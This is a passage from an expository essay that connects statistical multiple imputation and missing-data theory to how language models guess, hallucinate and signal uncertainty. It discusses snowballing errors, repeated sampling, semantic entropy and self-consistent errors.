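The usual way to satisfy the condition is the one from the gas example. If θ stands for the parameters of the imputation model, each completed dataset needs two draws:

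θ* from P(θ | Y_obs), then Y_mis* from P(Y_mis | θ*, Y_obs)

This is equivalent to drawing the missing values from their posterior predictive distribution,

P(Y_mis | Y_obs) = ∫ P(Y_mis | θ, Y_obs) P(θ | Y_obs) dθ

which averages over every set of parameters in proportion to how well the observed data support it. The procedure guarantees little if the model is a bad one, and a method is only ever proper for a particular quantity and a particular cause of missingness. Murray's example is a bell-curve model fitted to skewed data, such as incomes. It may give valid results for the mean and invalid ones for the top percentiles.

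Uncertainty about the parameters matters less in large samples, but for a question about a subgroup, the relevant sample size is that of the subgroup. A language model's training text is enormous, yet it may mention a given person's birthday once or never. The model's weights also stay fixed across repeated answers to the same question, which is reason to doubt that those answers are proper imputations.

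### Three faults

An imputed value can mislead because the draws vary too little, because they come from a wrong model, or because the value is no longer marked as imputed. A language model's answer can have any one of these faults without the others.

The gas simulations measured one fault, too little spread. Scoring the methods by how close they come to the true values won't reveal it, since the typical error in the slope was 0.063 for the method with 65% coverage and 0.066 for the one with 95%. According to *What is a good imputation under MAR missingness?* (Näf, Scornet and Josse, 2024), such scores are widely used and even favour methods that fill in averages. A language model's answers have too little spread if its temperature is so low that it repeats one birthday when the evidence is consistent with many.

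A wrong model can produce draws that are widely spread but in the wrong place, as Manski complained. More data can make this worse because, as Murray points out, the parameters then settle on the best of the wrong models, and the stated standard error becomes small compared with the bias.

The mark is lost when a reader or a program mistakes an imputed value for an observed one. Multiple imputation is fairly safe from this. The Stan statistical software guide *Multiple imputation* notes that the analysis doesn't need to distinguish imputed values from observed ones, because it can treat each table as complete and let the differences between tables represent the uncertainty. A single table has no others to compare with, so R is the only record that anything was missing.

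An unhedged answer such as "15 June" has certainly lost its mark, but one answer can't show whether it has the other two faults. With m = 1 the formula for B divides by zero, so a single draw gives no information about spread. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday suggest that its draws varied, but they don't show that its model was bad. Three dates picked at random from the whole year would all miss autumn about 42% of the time, since (3/4)³ ≈ 0.42. The three answers are therefore consistent with a model that had a sensible distribution of birthdays and whose only fault was not marking its answers as guesses.

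### Guesses that become evidence

The mark can also disappear in the middle of a reply, because the tokens a language model generates become part of the text it continues, and nothing records which of them were guesses.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyzed the problem at DeepMind with a small example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that gets opened. Now the model has to choose without being told θ. It has no reason to prefer either box, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's choices in the recordings, it concludes that

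P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1

since nobody in the recordings opened box 1 unless the prize was there. It would have been just as certain about box 2. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a):

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2

A choice made in ignorance of θ says nothing about θ.

With text, θ is whatever the writer knew. People who write that someone was born on 15 June have usually looked it up or been told. A model trained to continue such text can generate the date as a guess and then continue as if a well-informed person had written it. Suppose a user supplies the words x₁ and x₃ and the model supplies x₂ in between. Ordinary conditioning gives

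P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₂ | θ, x₁) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ)

and Ortega and colleagues show that the factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) doesn't belong there, because it counts the model's own word as evidence of what the user knows.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated an imitator that plays five slot machines without being told which one pays best. In one run with ordinary conditioning, it chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, whereas the best machine pays out three times in four. When the imitator treated its past choices as interventions, it settled on the best machine in all three printed runs. The difference between the two methods becomes small if the text already reveals θ, and the paper describes a training method that would teach a model to discount its own actions. The argument concerns models trained to predict recorded behaviour, but chatbots get further training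 on their own outputs. That might correct some of this, so only experiments can show how far chatbots treat their own guesses as evidence.

Statisticians also condition on their own guesses, usually without harm. In chained equations, a common method described in Stan's guide, the program fills in one variable and then uses those values to fill in the next. A child with a large imputed height will therefore tend to get a large imputed weight. Each completed table is consistent, but the tables start from different draws, so comparing them shows how uncertain the child's imputed values are. A chatbot's reply is like one of these tables. If it begins with a birthday of 15 June, it may then give a matching star sign and age. These details agree because each was generated to fit the ones before, so their agreement is no evidence that the date is right.

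### Snowballing errors

In the early experiments on this effect, the models could often have avoided the later errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked in a new session, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

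GPT-4 began 96% of its answers with "yes" or "no", and ChatGPT 98%. Zhang and colleagues argue that the single step before the first word isn't enough for a model of this type to work out whether a large number is prime. So the first word is a guess that fills in for a calculation the model hasn't done, and the explanation that follows has to fit that guess. GPT-4 got 17% of the questions right and ChatGPT 40%. When the team separately asked each model about the false claims in its own explanations, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. The correct reply to every check was "no", so a general tendency to say "no" could have raised both figures.

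Raising the temperature made little difference, but asking the models to think step by step helped a great deal. They then answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime-number questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors were snowballing errors, because a mistake in one step led to mistakes in the next.

Those models are long out of date, and the questions were chosen to induce errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the effect more cleanly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained everything the model needed, so no knowledge was missing. The team then varied the share of errors in the record of the model's earlier answers.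 When the record had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start because the text was long. It fell further with every increase in the share of planted errors.

Larger models were just as susceptible. The planted errors did not affect "thinking" models, which generate reasoning before they answer. The difficulty of each step also seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models correctly maintain a counter that only goes up by one under conditions where they fail to maintain the running total.

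Reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because the reasoning is generated text too. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes cases where a model's earlier reasoning steps lead it to get a fact wrong, although it answers correctly when asked for that fact alone. Sinha planted errors in the answers from previous turns, which a thinking model can recompute, but an error in the current chain of reasoning is harder to recover from.

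Longer answers contain more claims for an error to spread to. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked such answers claim by claim. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of the two probabilities rose with size, from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the one with 8 billion parameters. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster, but the probabilities themselves are more encouraging than their ratio. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 0.74 to 0.29 as the models grew. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives a chance of roughly 0.80 and 0.50 after an unsupported claim. The larger model therefore improved in both cases, but less after an unsupported claim.

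Snowballing may not explain all of the pattern. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) raises the possibility of "facts exhaustion", in which a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and fills the rest of a long answer with details it is less sure of. Bad claims would then cluster near the end even if none caused another. Chakrabarti's better evidence comes from an intervention that used a stronger model's probabilities to damp choices where the disagreement between the two models was unusual. Doing this only in the gap between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of the second errors. This supports a causal link, but the method is of limited use as a remedy because it requires a better model.

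The same experiments suggest why follow-on errors are hard to detect. The model's uncertainty about its next token jumps at the first invented claim but falls by half within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model takes three to five tokens to fall as far. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, was about 30% lower for follow-on errors than for the first one. Rubin's rules may explain this. If five completed tables all contain the same wrong guess, the differences between them don't reflect any uncertainty about it, so B, the between-imputation variance, is too small. Similarly, continuations sampled after an invented birthday all share that birthday, so measuring the model's uncertainty about it requires sampling again from before it was written.

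Errors also spread between turns and between programs. *MedBench v5* (2026) tests medical models on cases in which some of the evidence is missing or arrives late. Once a model made an unsupported claim, it tended to keep the claim in later turns and use it in its diagnosis. Openly contradicting the claim sometimes made the model more cautious but didn't reliably stop it from keeping and using the claim.

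*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows false figures through a chain of four AI agents, each working on the previous agent's text. A false figure starts as a bare number that anyone could check against a reference and ends up inside an approved conclusion, and GPT-4o's detection rate drops by 21 percentage points along the way. A check at the first handover caught 75% of the false figures. Checking at every handover left 42 percentage points fewer of them in the final text than using the same tools only at the end.

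## Repeated sampling as a form of multiple imputation

If a user asks a model the same question in ten separate sessions, each answer starts from the question alone, so a guess in one answer can't influence the next. Van Buuren treats the ten answers as multiple imputations. On this view, a model that receives only part of a text fills in the rest each time it answers, and the differences between its answers show how much the missing part matters. The two procedures correspond as follows:

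| Multiple imputation | Repeated sampling from a language model |
|---|---|
| Quantity of interest, Q | The correct answer to the question |
| Observed data | The part of the context that is in the prompt |
| Missing data | The rest of the context |
| Imputation model | The model's implicit guess at the rest of the context |
| Analysis model | The model's way of answering from the whole context |
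| Estimate from one completed dataset, Q_l | One sampled answer |
| Pooled estimate, Q̄ | The shares of the different answers |
| Between-imputation variance, B | Response entropy, H |
| Within-imputation variance, U | The token probabilities of a single answer (not used) |

A statistician fills in the table first and analyses it afterwards. A language model does both in a single step, so nobody can inspect the passage it has supposedly filled in, and it may well go from question to answer without forming one. This doesn't hurt the comparison much. In any coherent probability model, the chance of an answer y to a question q, given the observed context C_obs, is an average over everything that the missing context C_mis could contain:

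P(y | q, C_obs) = Σ P(y | q, C_obs, C_mis) P(C_mis | q, C_obs)

A model whose answers followed this distribution would behave as if it had imputed the passage, whatever happened inside it.

When the answers are numbers, Rubin's rules apply directly. Van Buuren imagines a model that reads a caregiver's report about a child and estimates a developmental score although some information is missing. Repeated scores would then give an interval. (The rules also need a within-imputation variance, and a bare score comes without one.) Verbal answers have no variance, so van Buuren measures their spread by entropy:

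H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of the draws that give answer k. The paper prints five answers to the question about the theme of Super Bowl 50, all without the passage. "Celebration of Champions" appears twice and three other answers appear once each, so the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and H is about 1.33. If all the answers agree, H is 0. If ten answers all differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. Van Buuren compares entropy with a simpler measure, "confidence", which is the share of the most frequent answer (0.4 in this example).

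Van Buuren takes from multiple imputation the criterion that uncertainty should grow with the amount of missing information. This is weaker than Rubin's definition of a proper method, which also requires the spread to have the right size. The criterion can hold only on average, because new information sometimes increases uncertainty. For example, a careful reader should become less certain of a person's birthday after finding a second document that gives a different date.

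### Shortening the passage

Van Buuren tested the criterion on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a short phrase from the passage. The experiment used 400 passages with one question each. GPT-4o mini received the first 0, 10, 30, 50 or 100% of each passage's characters and answered in one to three words. It answered each question ten times at each level, in separate requests at a temperature of 0.7.

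Accuracy fell at each step as the passage got shorter, and entropy rose. Confidence also fell, but much more slowly. The contrast was greatest in a subset of 148 "context-sensitive" questions. Without the passage, accuracy on these questions was 0.05, but the most frequent answer still made up 0.52 of the draws. Treating agreement between the draws as the probability of being correct would therefore have overestimated accuracy by a factor of about ten.

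Some of this contrast follows from how van Buuren chose the subset. A question qualified only if the full passage raised accuracy by at least 0.6. Its answers also had to have an entropy of at least 0.5 without the passage and close to zero with it. Van Buuren acknowledges that this selection favours entropy, and reports that the full sample shows the same pattern more weakly.

Regressing accuracy on each measure gives a fairer comparison. In the full sample, entropy explained 24–25% of the variance in accuracy and confidence explained 19–21%. The largest gap in R-squared was 0.057, when half the passage was present. Van Buuren reports these figures without standard errors. Entropy looks like the better measure, but only slightly, which is unsurprising because both measures summarize the same ten answers. Both leave most of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

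Van Buuren also proposes a "resolution ratio", the fraction of the original uncertainty that a piece of context removes. If H_0 is the entropy with no passage and H(α) the entropy with a fraction α of it, then

ρ_R(α) = max(0, H_0 − H(α)) / H_0

and the ratio is 0 by definition if H_0 is 0. Take the Super Bowl theme, with H_0 = 1.33. If half the passage led the model to give one answer eight times and another twice, the entropy would be 0.50 and the ratio (1.33 − 0.50) / 1.33, or about 0.62. The ratio is easy to compute for any chatbot, because it needs only two sets of answers and no access to the model's internals.

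With the full passage, the ratio in the full sample was 0.81. It must have been calculated either from the average entropies or only from the questions whose answers varied to begin with. Almost a quarter of the 400 questions had an H_0 of zero and would have counted as 0 in a plain average, making 0.81 impossible. About a fifth of the entropy remained even though no information was missing any more. Part of it probably comes from the model wording the same answer in different ways.

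The ratio measures agreement, so it doesn't show whether the context was true. A misleading passage that changed five different guesses into the same wrong answer would get the maximum score of 1.

### Memorized, biased and uncertain

Van Buuren sorts the questions by what happened when the passage was removed:

| Regime | With the full passage | With no passage | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | Always right | Always right | 54 (13.5%) |
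| Biased | Always right | The same wrong answer every time | 41 (10.2%) |
| Uncertain | Always right | Answers vary | 175 (43.8%) |
| Other | | | 130 (32.5%) |

The "other" questions seem to be those on which at least one of the ten answers did not match the correct one, even with the full passage provided. That is a lot of failures for a task that amounts to copying a phrase, and strict string matching may account for some of them.

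The criterion fails on biased questions. The model answered 216 questions reliably with the passage but not without it. On 41 of these (19%), the answers without the passage showed no spread, so entropy would have given a user no warning. The resolution ratio also misses these questions, because it gives them a 0, the same as memorized ones, even though the passage changed every answer from wrong to right.

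Van Buuren's example of bias is the question "What does AFC stand for?" In the passage about the Super Bowl, it stands for American Football Conference. Without the passage, the model answered "Asian Football Confederation", which is also a correct expansion. The missing information is which AFC the user means, so the answer can't be called wrong when the model wasn't given the passage. But the model did not detect, or at least did not show, that the question was ambiguous. Ideally, the ten draws would have been split between the two organizations, and a good assistant would have asked which one the user meant.

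Ambiguity is a general problem for methods based on sampling. Sampled answers may vary widely because the model lacks a fact or because the user left something out, and entropy alone can't distinguish the two. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, cites evidence that these methods get much worse when the question is vague. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding information about ambiguity improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure studied.

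The experiment is also narrow. It used one small model from 2024, and cutting passages from the end removes information unevenly. If the answer is in the last sentence, half a passage may be no better than none. Ten identical draws also don't prove that a model would always give the same answer. A model that gives one answer with a probability of 90% will produce it ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). If van Buuren had sampled more often, some of the biased questions might have proved uncertain.

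### Is softmax to blame?

When a model concentrates probability on the leading answer even though the prompt is uninformative, the concentration comes from the model's token scores, which training determines, and from the temperature. Van Buuren's setting of 0.7 narrows the spread. Van Buuren suggests that the overconfidence comes from softmax, the formula that turns the scores into probabilities, because it causes this concentration. This is doubtful, because if K tokens have equal scores, softmax gives each of them a probability of 1/K, and with suitable scores it can produce any set of nonzero probabilities.

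Several recent papers suggest that training reduces the variety of a model's output. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. When asked for a story beginning "Once upon a time", the instruction-tuned versions produced much less varied stories, and larger models mostly produced less varied stories than smaller ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 models through their training stages and finds that the same training method narrows the output by different amounts depending on the data. Base and tuned models both use softmax, so softmax can't explain the difference between them.

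These results are mostly about stories and reasoning rather than facts, and the details are unsettled. According to *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), researchers disagree even about whether one common reinforcement-learning method raises or lowers entropy. Still, training seems a much more likely cause than the formula.

As a remedy, van Buuren proposes something like predictive mean matching. In this method, a statistician finds people whose predicted value is close to the predicted value for the person whose value is missing, picks one of these "donors" at random and copies their recorded value. A language model asked for someone's eye colour would similarly draw from the colours in the population. If the prompt mentioned the person's hair colour, the pool of donors would shrink and the entropy would fall.

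A softmax model can already do this if its probabilities match the population, so the proposal makes more sense as a training goal than as a replacement for softmax. Van Buuren hasn't tested it, and it isn't clear what the donors would be, since a model's weights don't contain a list of cases. The proposal suits some facts better than others. Eye colour follows population patterns, but the donors for Adam Kalai's birthday could supply only other people's birthdays. The answers would vary as they should, but nearly all would be wrong, so they would still need a mark.

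### Can draws from fixed weights be proper?

A more basic objection to treating repeated answers as proper imputations is that a language model's weights are the same for every draw. The line in the gas-consumption simulations was fixed in the same way, which made the intervals too narrow.

Fixed weights can still produce predictions that include uncertainty about the parameters. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads twice in two tosses. The best-fitting bias is 100% heads, and an analyst who treated it as known would impute heads for every missing toss. A Bayesian who at first considered every bias equally likely would average over all of them and give the next toss a 3/4 chance of heads. This posterior predictive probability comes from a formula with no random element, (h + 1) / (n + 2), where h is the number of heads in n tosses. A network trained to predict many such sequences does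 badly if it is certain after two heads, so training pushes it towards the same 3/4.

In this reply, the parameters that need redrawing describe the world (here, the coin's bias), and the network's weights correspond to the formula. One answer from a good enough predictor is then a valid draw of one missing value, but problems arise when several missing values depend on the same unknown.

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) show this with two coins in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*. One coin is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. The chance of heads on the next toss is 1/2 for both, so any number of separate draws of the next toss will look the same. But the share of heads in 100 future tosses will almost certainly be near 50% for the fair coin, while for the other it will be either 0 or 100%.

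Sampling can distinguish the coins only if the model generates a whole sequence, with each toss conditioned on the earlier simulated ones. With the stuck coin, a first simulated toss of heads makes all the others heads too. That first toss has the same effect as redrawing the parameter, although the weights never change. Each sequence is one completed dataset, and the differences between sequences reflect the uncertainty due to the missing data. Cai and colleagues prove that if the model of the sequences is correct, a quantity calculated from a completed sequence is a valid posterior draw of that quantity. They note that when a standard Bayesian model underlies the data, their procedure matches multiple imputation.

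They describe this as a missing-data view of uncertainty. When a news site publishes an article, it could describe its uncertainty as ignorance of the article's hidden quality, or as missing the clicks of everyone who hasn't seen the article yet. The second description suits a language model well, because the model can read the headline and the first few reactions and then predict the next one. In their tests, methods that looked only one outcome ahead did badly at deciding which articles to try out.

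Conditioning on simulated outcomes is known to statisticians as predictive resampling. Each simulated sequence remains a hypothetical, and only the comparison between sequences is used. This differs from the mistake that Ortega and colleagues warned about, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence. As *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) explains, independent simulated paths give independent, approximate draws from the posterior. *TabMGP* (2025) applies predictive resampling to TabPFN, a network for tabular data whose weights stay fixed.

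Van Buuren's ten answers are one-step draws, which show how uncertain a single answer is but not why. A model asked to call a coin toss should split its answers evenly, with an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and so should a model asked whether a person was born in an odd or even year when it has no information about the year. More information would reduce the uncertainty only about the birth year. If a researcher used separate one-step draws to fill a thousand gaps that share an unknown cause, the errors would seem to cancel and the average would look far too precise.

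### Estimating errors from imagined examples

*Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses imagined data to predict how often a model will make errors. It studies in-context learning, in which the prompt contains solved examples followed by an unsolved case. One prompt contains news snippets labelled World, Sports, Business or Science, followed by an unlabelled snippet about two British canoeists. Llama 2 7B got the label wrong in six of 24 answers, mostly by making up labels such as "Olympics".

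The method assumes that a hidden rule connects the cases with their labels, and it counts an answer as a hallucination if the answer is improbable under that rule. Nobody can observe the rule, so the model first continues the list with examples of its own. Each continuation stands for one rule compatible with the real examples. The model then answers the unsolved case from the real examples alone, and the program checks whether this answer is among the least probable ones when the model is also given the generated examples. The estimated hallucination rate is the share of such improbable answers, averaged over many continuations. If the real examples determine the rule, the continuations agree with one another and the estimated rate is low.

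On simulated regression problems, where the researchers could calculate the true rate, the estimate followed it closely but was somewhat low, especially with many examples. With Llama 2 7B, the estimate also matched the error rate on three language tasks, including the news labels. It didn't match the error rate on three others, including deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing, and the model did little better than chance on those tasks. Jesson and colleagues have to assume that the model's predictions are close to the correct posterior predictive distribution. That assumption is least safe when the model is bad at the task, which is also when a user most needs to be warned about errors.

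### Tests of coherence

Whether real models meet this assumption is partly testable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, imagine a drug trial with 100 patients in which the company has results for 50 and asks a language model to generate the rest. The invented patients add no information, so on average they shouldn't change the prediction for the next real one:

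E[P(next | data, invented data)] = P(next | data)

This is called the martingale property. A model that violates it draws conclusions from data it made up, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucinations".

Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 on simple artificial data. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model when they invented 25 more. GPT-4 was the main exception. More models drifted out of that range when they invented 100 tosses. With data from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

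Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models aren't exactly coherent but ask how much this costs in accuracy. They gave two Qwen2.5 models sequences with two or four possible outcomes. After 256 observations, the models' predictions were only 0.011 to 0.039 bits worse per outcome than those of the ideal Bayesian predictor. (This is after a small adjustment that prevents any outcome from having zero probability.)

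After 256 observations, little uncertainty about the parameters remains, so those numbers are a weak test of whether the models account for it. In a more relevant comparison, Chlon and colleagues also calculated the predictions of a "plug-in" predictor, which treats the best-fitting parameters as known, just as an improper imputation method does. The models were closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the plug-in predictor, and the difference was largest when they had seen few observations. They did worse on a harder task, predicting numbers from two variables, where the smaller model still lost 0.318 bits per prediction after 100 examples.

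I think the objection about fixed weights therefore fails in principle and partly survives in practice.

Fixed weights don't rule out proper draws, and some models come close to them on simple sequences. But neither set of experiments covers obscure facts, such as a birthday, that may appear in the training data once or not at all.

Asking for all the answers in one session is a bad shortcut because the model's probabilities can drift, which Van Buuren's separate requests avoid. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy was 50% with this procedure and 78% when the model answered each question once. Starting the list with five answers from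 separate sessions brought accuracy back to 78%. Yet on the same questions, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy was wider than with direct questions (0.20 against 0.11), so a coherent set of answers can still be badly calibrated.

### Counting meanings instead of strings

Van Buuren's entropy treats two answers as different if their wording still differs after some cleanup. This is less of a problem for short answers, but a model that writes full sentences can express the same fact in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues had already addressed this in 2024 with "semantic entropy", which groups answers by meaning before computing entropy.

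The method has three steps. First, the model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1. Then a second language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. Finally, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster c and calculates

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each cluster works about as well. Suppose the model answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times. The entropy is 1.09 if each wording counts as a separate answer, but 0 if the answers are grouped by meaning, because all ten fall in one cluster.

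Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. For SQuAD, one of the question sets, they withheld the passages, as van Buuren later did at the lowest level of context. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, ordinary entropy 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true 0.698. The models are now old, but researchers still use semantic entropy as a baseline.

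Semantic entropy depends on clustering the answers sensibly. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1 October 1998" and sometimes as "1998", the method put these in separate clusters and wrongly flagged a confabulation. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) points out that if every answer lands in its own cluster, the count-based version always gives the same value, however similar the answers are. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) adds that a question with several good answers gets a high entropy even if the model knows all of them. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every question needs ten answers and many comparisons. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a successor, semantic entropy probes, which take less computation and aim to provide the same signal without repeated sampling.

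Invented claims are even harder to detect in long answers. Semantic entropy is lower for claims that follow another invention, so the method detects them less well. Chakrabarti found 10,900 of these in the answers of four models, compared with 2,858 that began a run of inventions.

### When every draw agrees

Semantic entropy is also zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. In Rubin's rules this corresponds to B = 0, and adding more imputations doesn't reveal the error. *Semantic Energy* (2025) states that entropy reliably measures uncertainty only if the training data match the real world and the model matches the training data. Cai and colleagues' proof relies on a similar condition, that the model is correct.

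Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if the model's preferred answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning as that answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is often worse than guessing. Self-consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, so the method can rate them as more certain than correct answers, which sometimes vary a little.

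More worryingly, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this holds for newer models, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent errors from their definition of confabulation, but a user who gets a wrong answer cannot tell which kind it is.

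Detectors that use the model's internal activity did better on self-consistent errors, scoring from 0.69 to 0.86, though they too did worse on these than on other errors. When Tan and colleagues added a detector that used a second model's activity, the score for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions rose from 0.79 to 0.87. This is like trying a different imputation model instead of taking more draws from the first. It helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, but models that have learned the same popular misconception will agree on it.

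## When the reason for a gap matters

Neither sampling a model repeatedly nor comparing it with a second model accounts for why a fact is missing. Often the reason doesn't matter, but sometimes it is evidence about the missing value. For example, if heavier children avoid the scales, a missing weight is more likely to be a high one.

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data by what the chance of a gap depends on. In *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, van Buuren illustrates them with a weighing scale. If its batteries run out by chance, every object's weight is equally likely to be missing, and the weights are missing completely at random (MCAR). If the scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, the weights are missing at random (MAR), provided the analyst knows which surface each object stood on and nothing else affects the failures. If the scale fails more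 often for heavy objects, the weights are missing not at random (MNAR). Opinion poll data are also MNAR when people with weak opinions respond less often.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern as long as the observed data account for it. In symbols, with ψ for the parameters of whatever process produces the gaps:

MCAR: P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, ψ) = P(R | ψ)

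MAR: P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, ψ) = P(R | Y_obs, ψ)

MNAR: P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, ψ) depends on Y_mis, even given Y_obs

In the growth study, the weights would be MAR if girls refused to be weighed more often than boys, but refusal didn't depend on weight within either group. They would be MNAR if heavier boys refused more often than lighter ones.

### When the reason can be ignored

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can leave the cause of the gaps out of the analysis. For Bayesian and likelihood methods there are two conditions. The data must be missing at random, and ψ must be "distinct" from θ, the parameters that describe the data themselves. For a Bayesian, distinct means that learning one would tell the analyst nothing about the other:

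p(θ, ψ) = p(θ) p(ψ)

Missingness that meets both conditions is ignorable. The second condition rarely causes trouble, but it can fail. For example, a school nurse who knows that the pupils are heavy on average might therefore weigh fewer of them, choosing them by lottery. No child's own weight affects whether the nurse weighs that child, so the data are missing at random. But the number of missing weights is evidence about the average weight, so an analyst who ignores it wastes information.

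Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that statisticians define Rubin's first condition in two ways. Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, but most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Two statisticians once disagreed about whether a table with no gaps was missing at random. One said it was, because there were no missing values for the pattern to depend on, while the other said it wasn't, because a different value might have gone missing. Rubin's version is enough for a Bayesian who draws a conclusion from one dataset. A claim about how a method performs over many datasets generally needs the stronger version, and by analogy, so would a claim about how often a chatbot is right over many questions.

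If the missingness isn't ignorable, the analyst has to include R when filling the gaps. Bayes' rule gives

p(Y_mis | Y_obs, R) ∝ p(Y_mis | Y_obs) × p(R | Y_obs, Y_mis)

The first factor is the distribution an analyst would use when ignoring the cause of the gap. The second is the probability of this pattern of gaps for each possible missing value. If that probability is the same for every value, it cancels.

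Suppose that 70% of 15-year-old boys weigh about 60 kg and 30% weigh about 90 kg, and that 10% of the lighter boys and 50% of the heavier boys refuse to be weighed. Lighter boys who refuse make up 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 of all the boys, and heavier boys who refuse make up 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the probability that an unweighed boy is heavy is 0.15 / 0.22, or 68%. Among the boys who were weighed, only 19% are heavy. An analyst who treats the missing weights as ignorable will impute a heavy weight to only 19% of the unweighed boys.

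### Why the observed data can't settle it

The analyst in this example knew how often heavy boys refuse. Analysts seldom know this in practice, because calculating the rate requires the weights of the boys who refused.

In the growth study, a boy and a girl among the six children were not weighed. One analyst assumes that they resemble the weighed children of their own sex, which gives 62 kg for the boy, 52 kg for the girl and an overall mean of 57 kg. Another assumes that children who avoid the scales are 10 kg heavier, which raises the mean to about 60 kg. Both assumptions can fit the four recorded weights and the two gaps equally well, because they differ only in the values they give the missing weights.

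Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that any MNAR model fitted to a dataset has a MAR counterpart that fits exactly as well. The counterpart keeps everything the original model implies about the observed values and the pattern of gaps, but replaces its predictions for the missing values with the ones that MAR would require. Published tests of MAR against MNAR are therefore valid only if one already accepts the particular MNAR model being tested. Information from outside the dataset can help. If a researcher later persuades some of the reluctant children to step on the scales, their weights provide direct evidence about the missing values.

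*Multiple imputation and full law identifiability* (2024) shows that an analyst can draw imputations from the correct distributions if and only if the observable data determine the joint distribution of the values and the gaps (the "full law"). When the data determine only the distribution of the values, standard multiple imputation may fail, although other ways of imputing can sometimes still recover that distribution.

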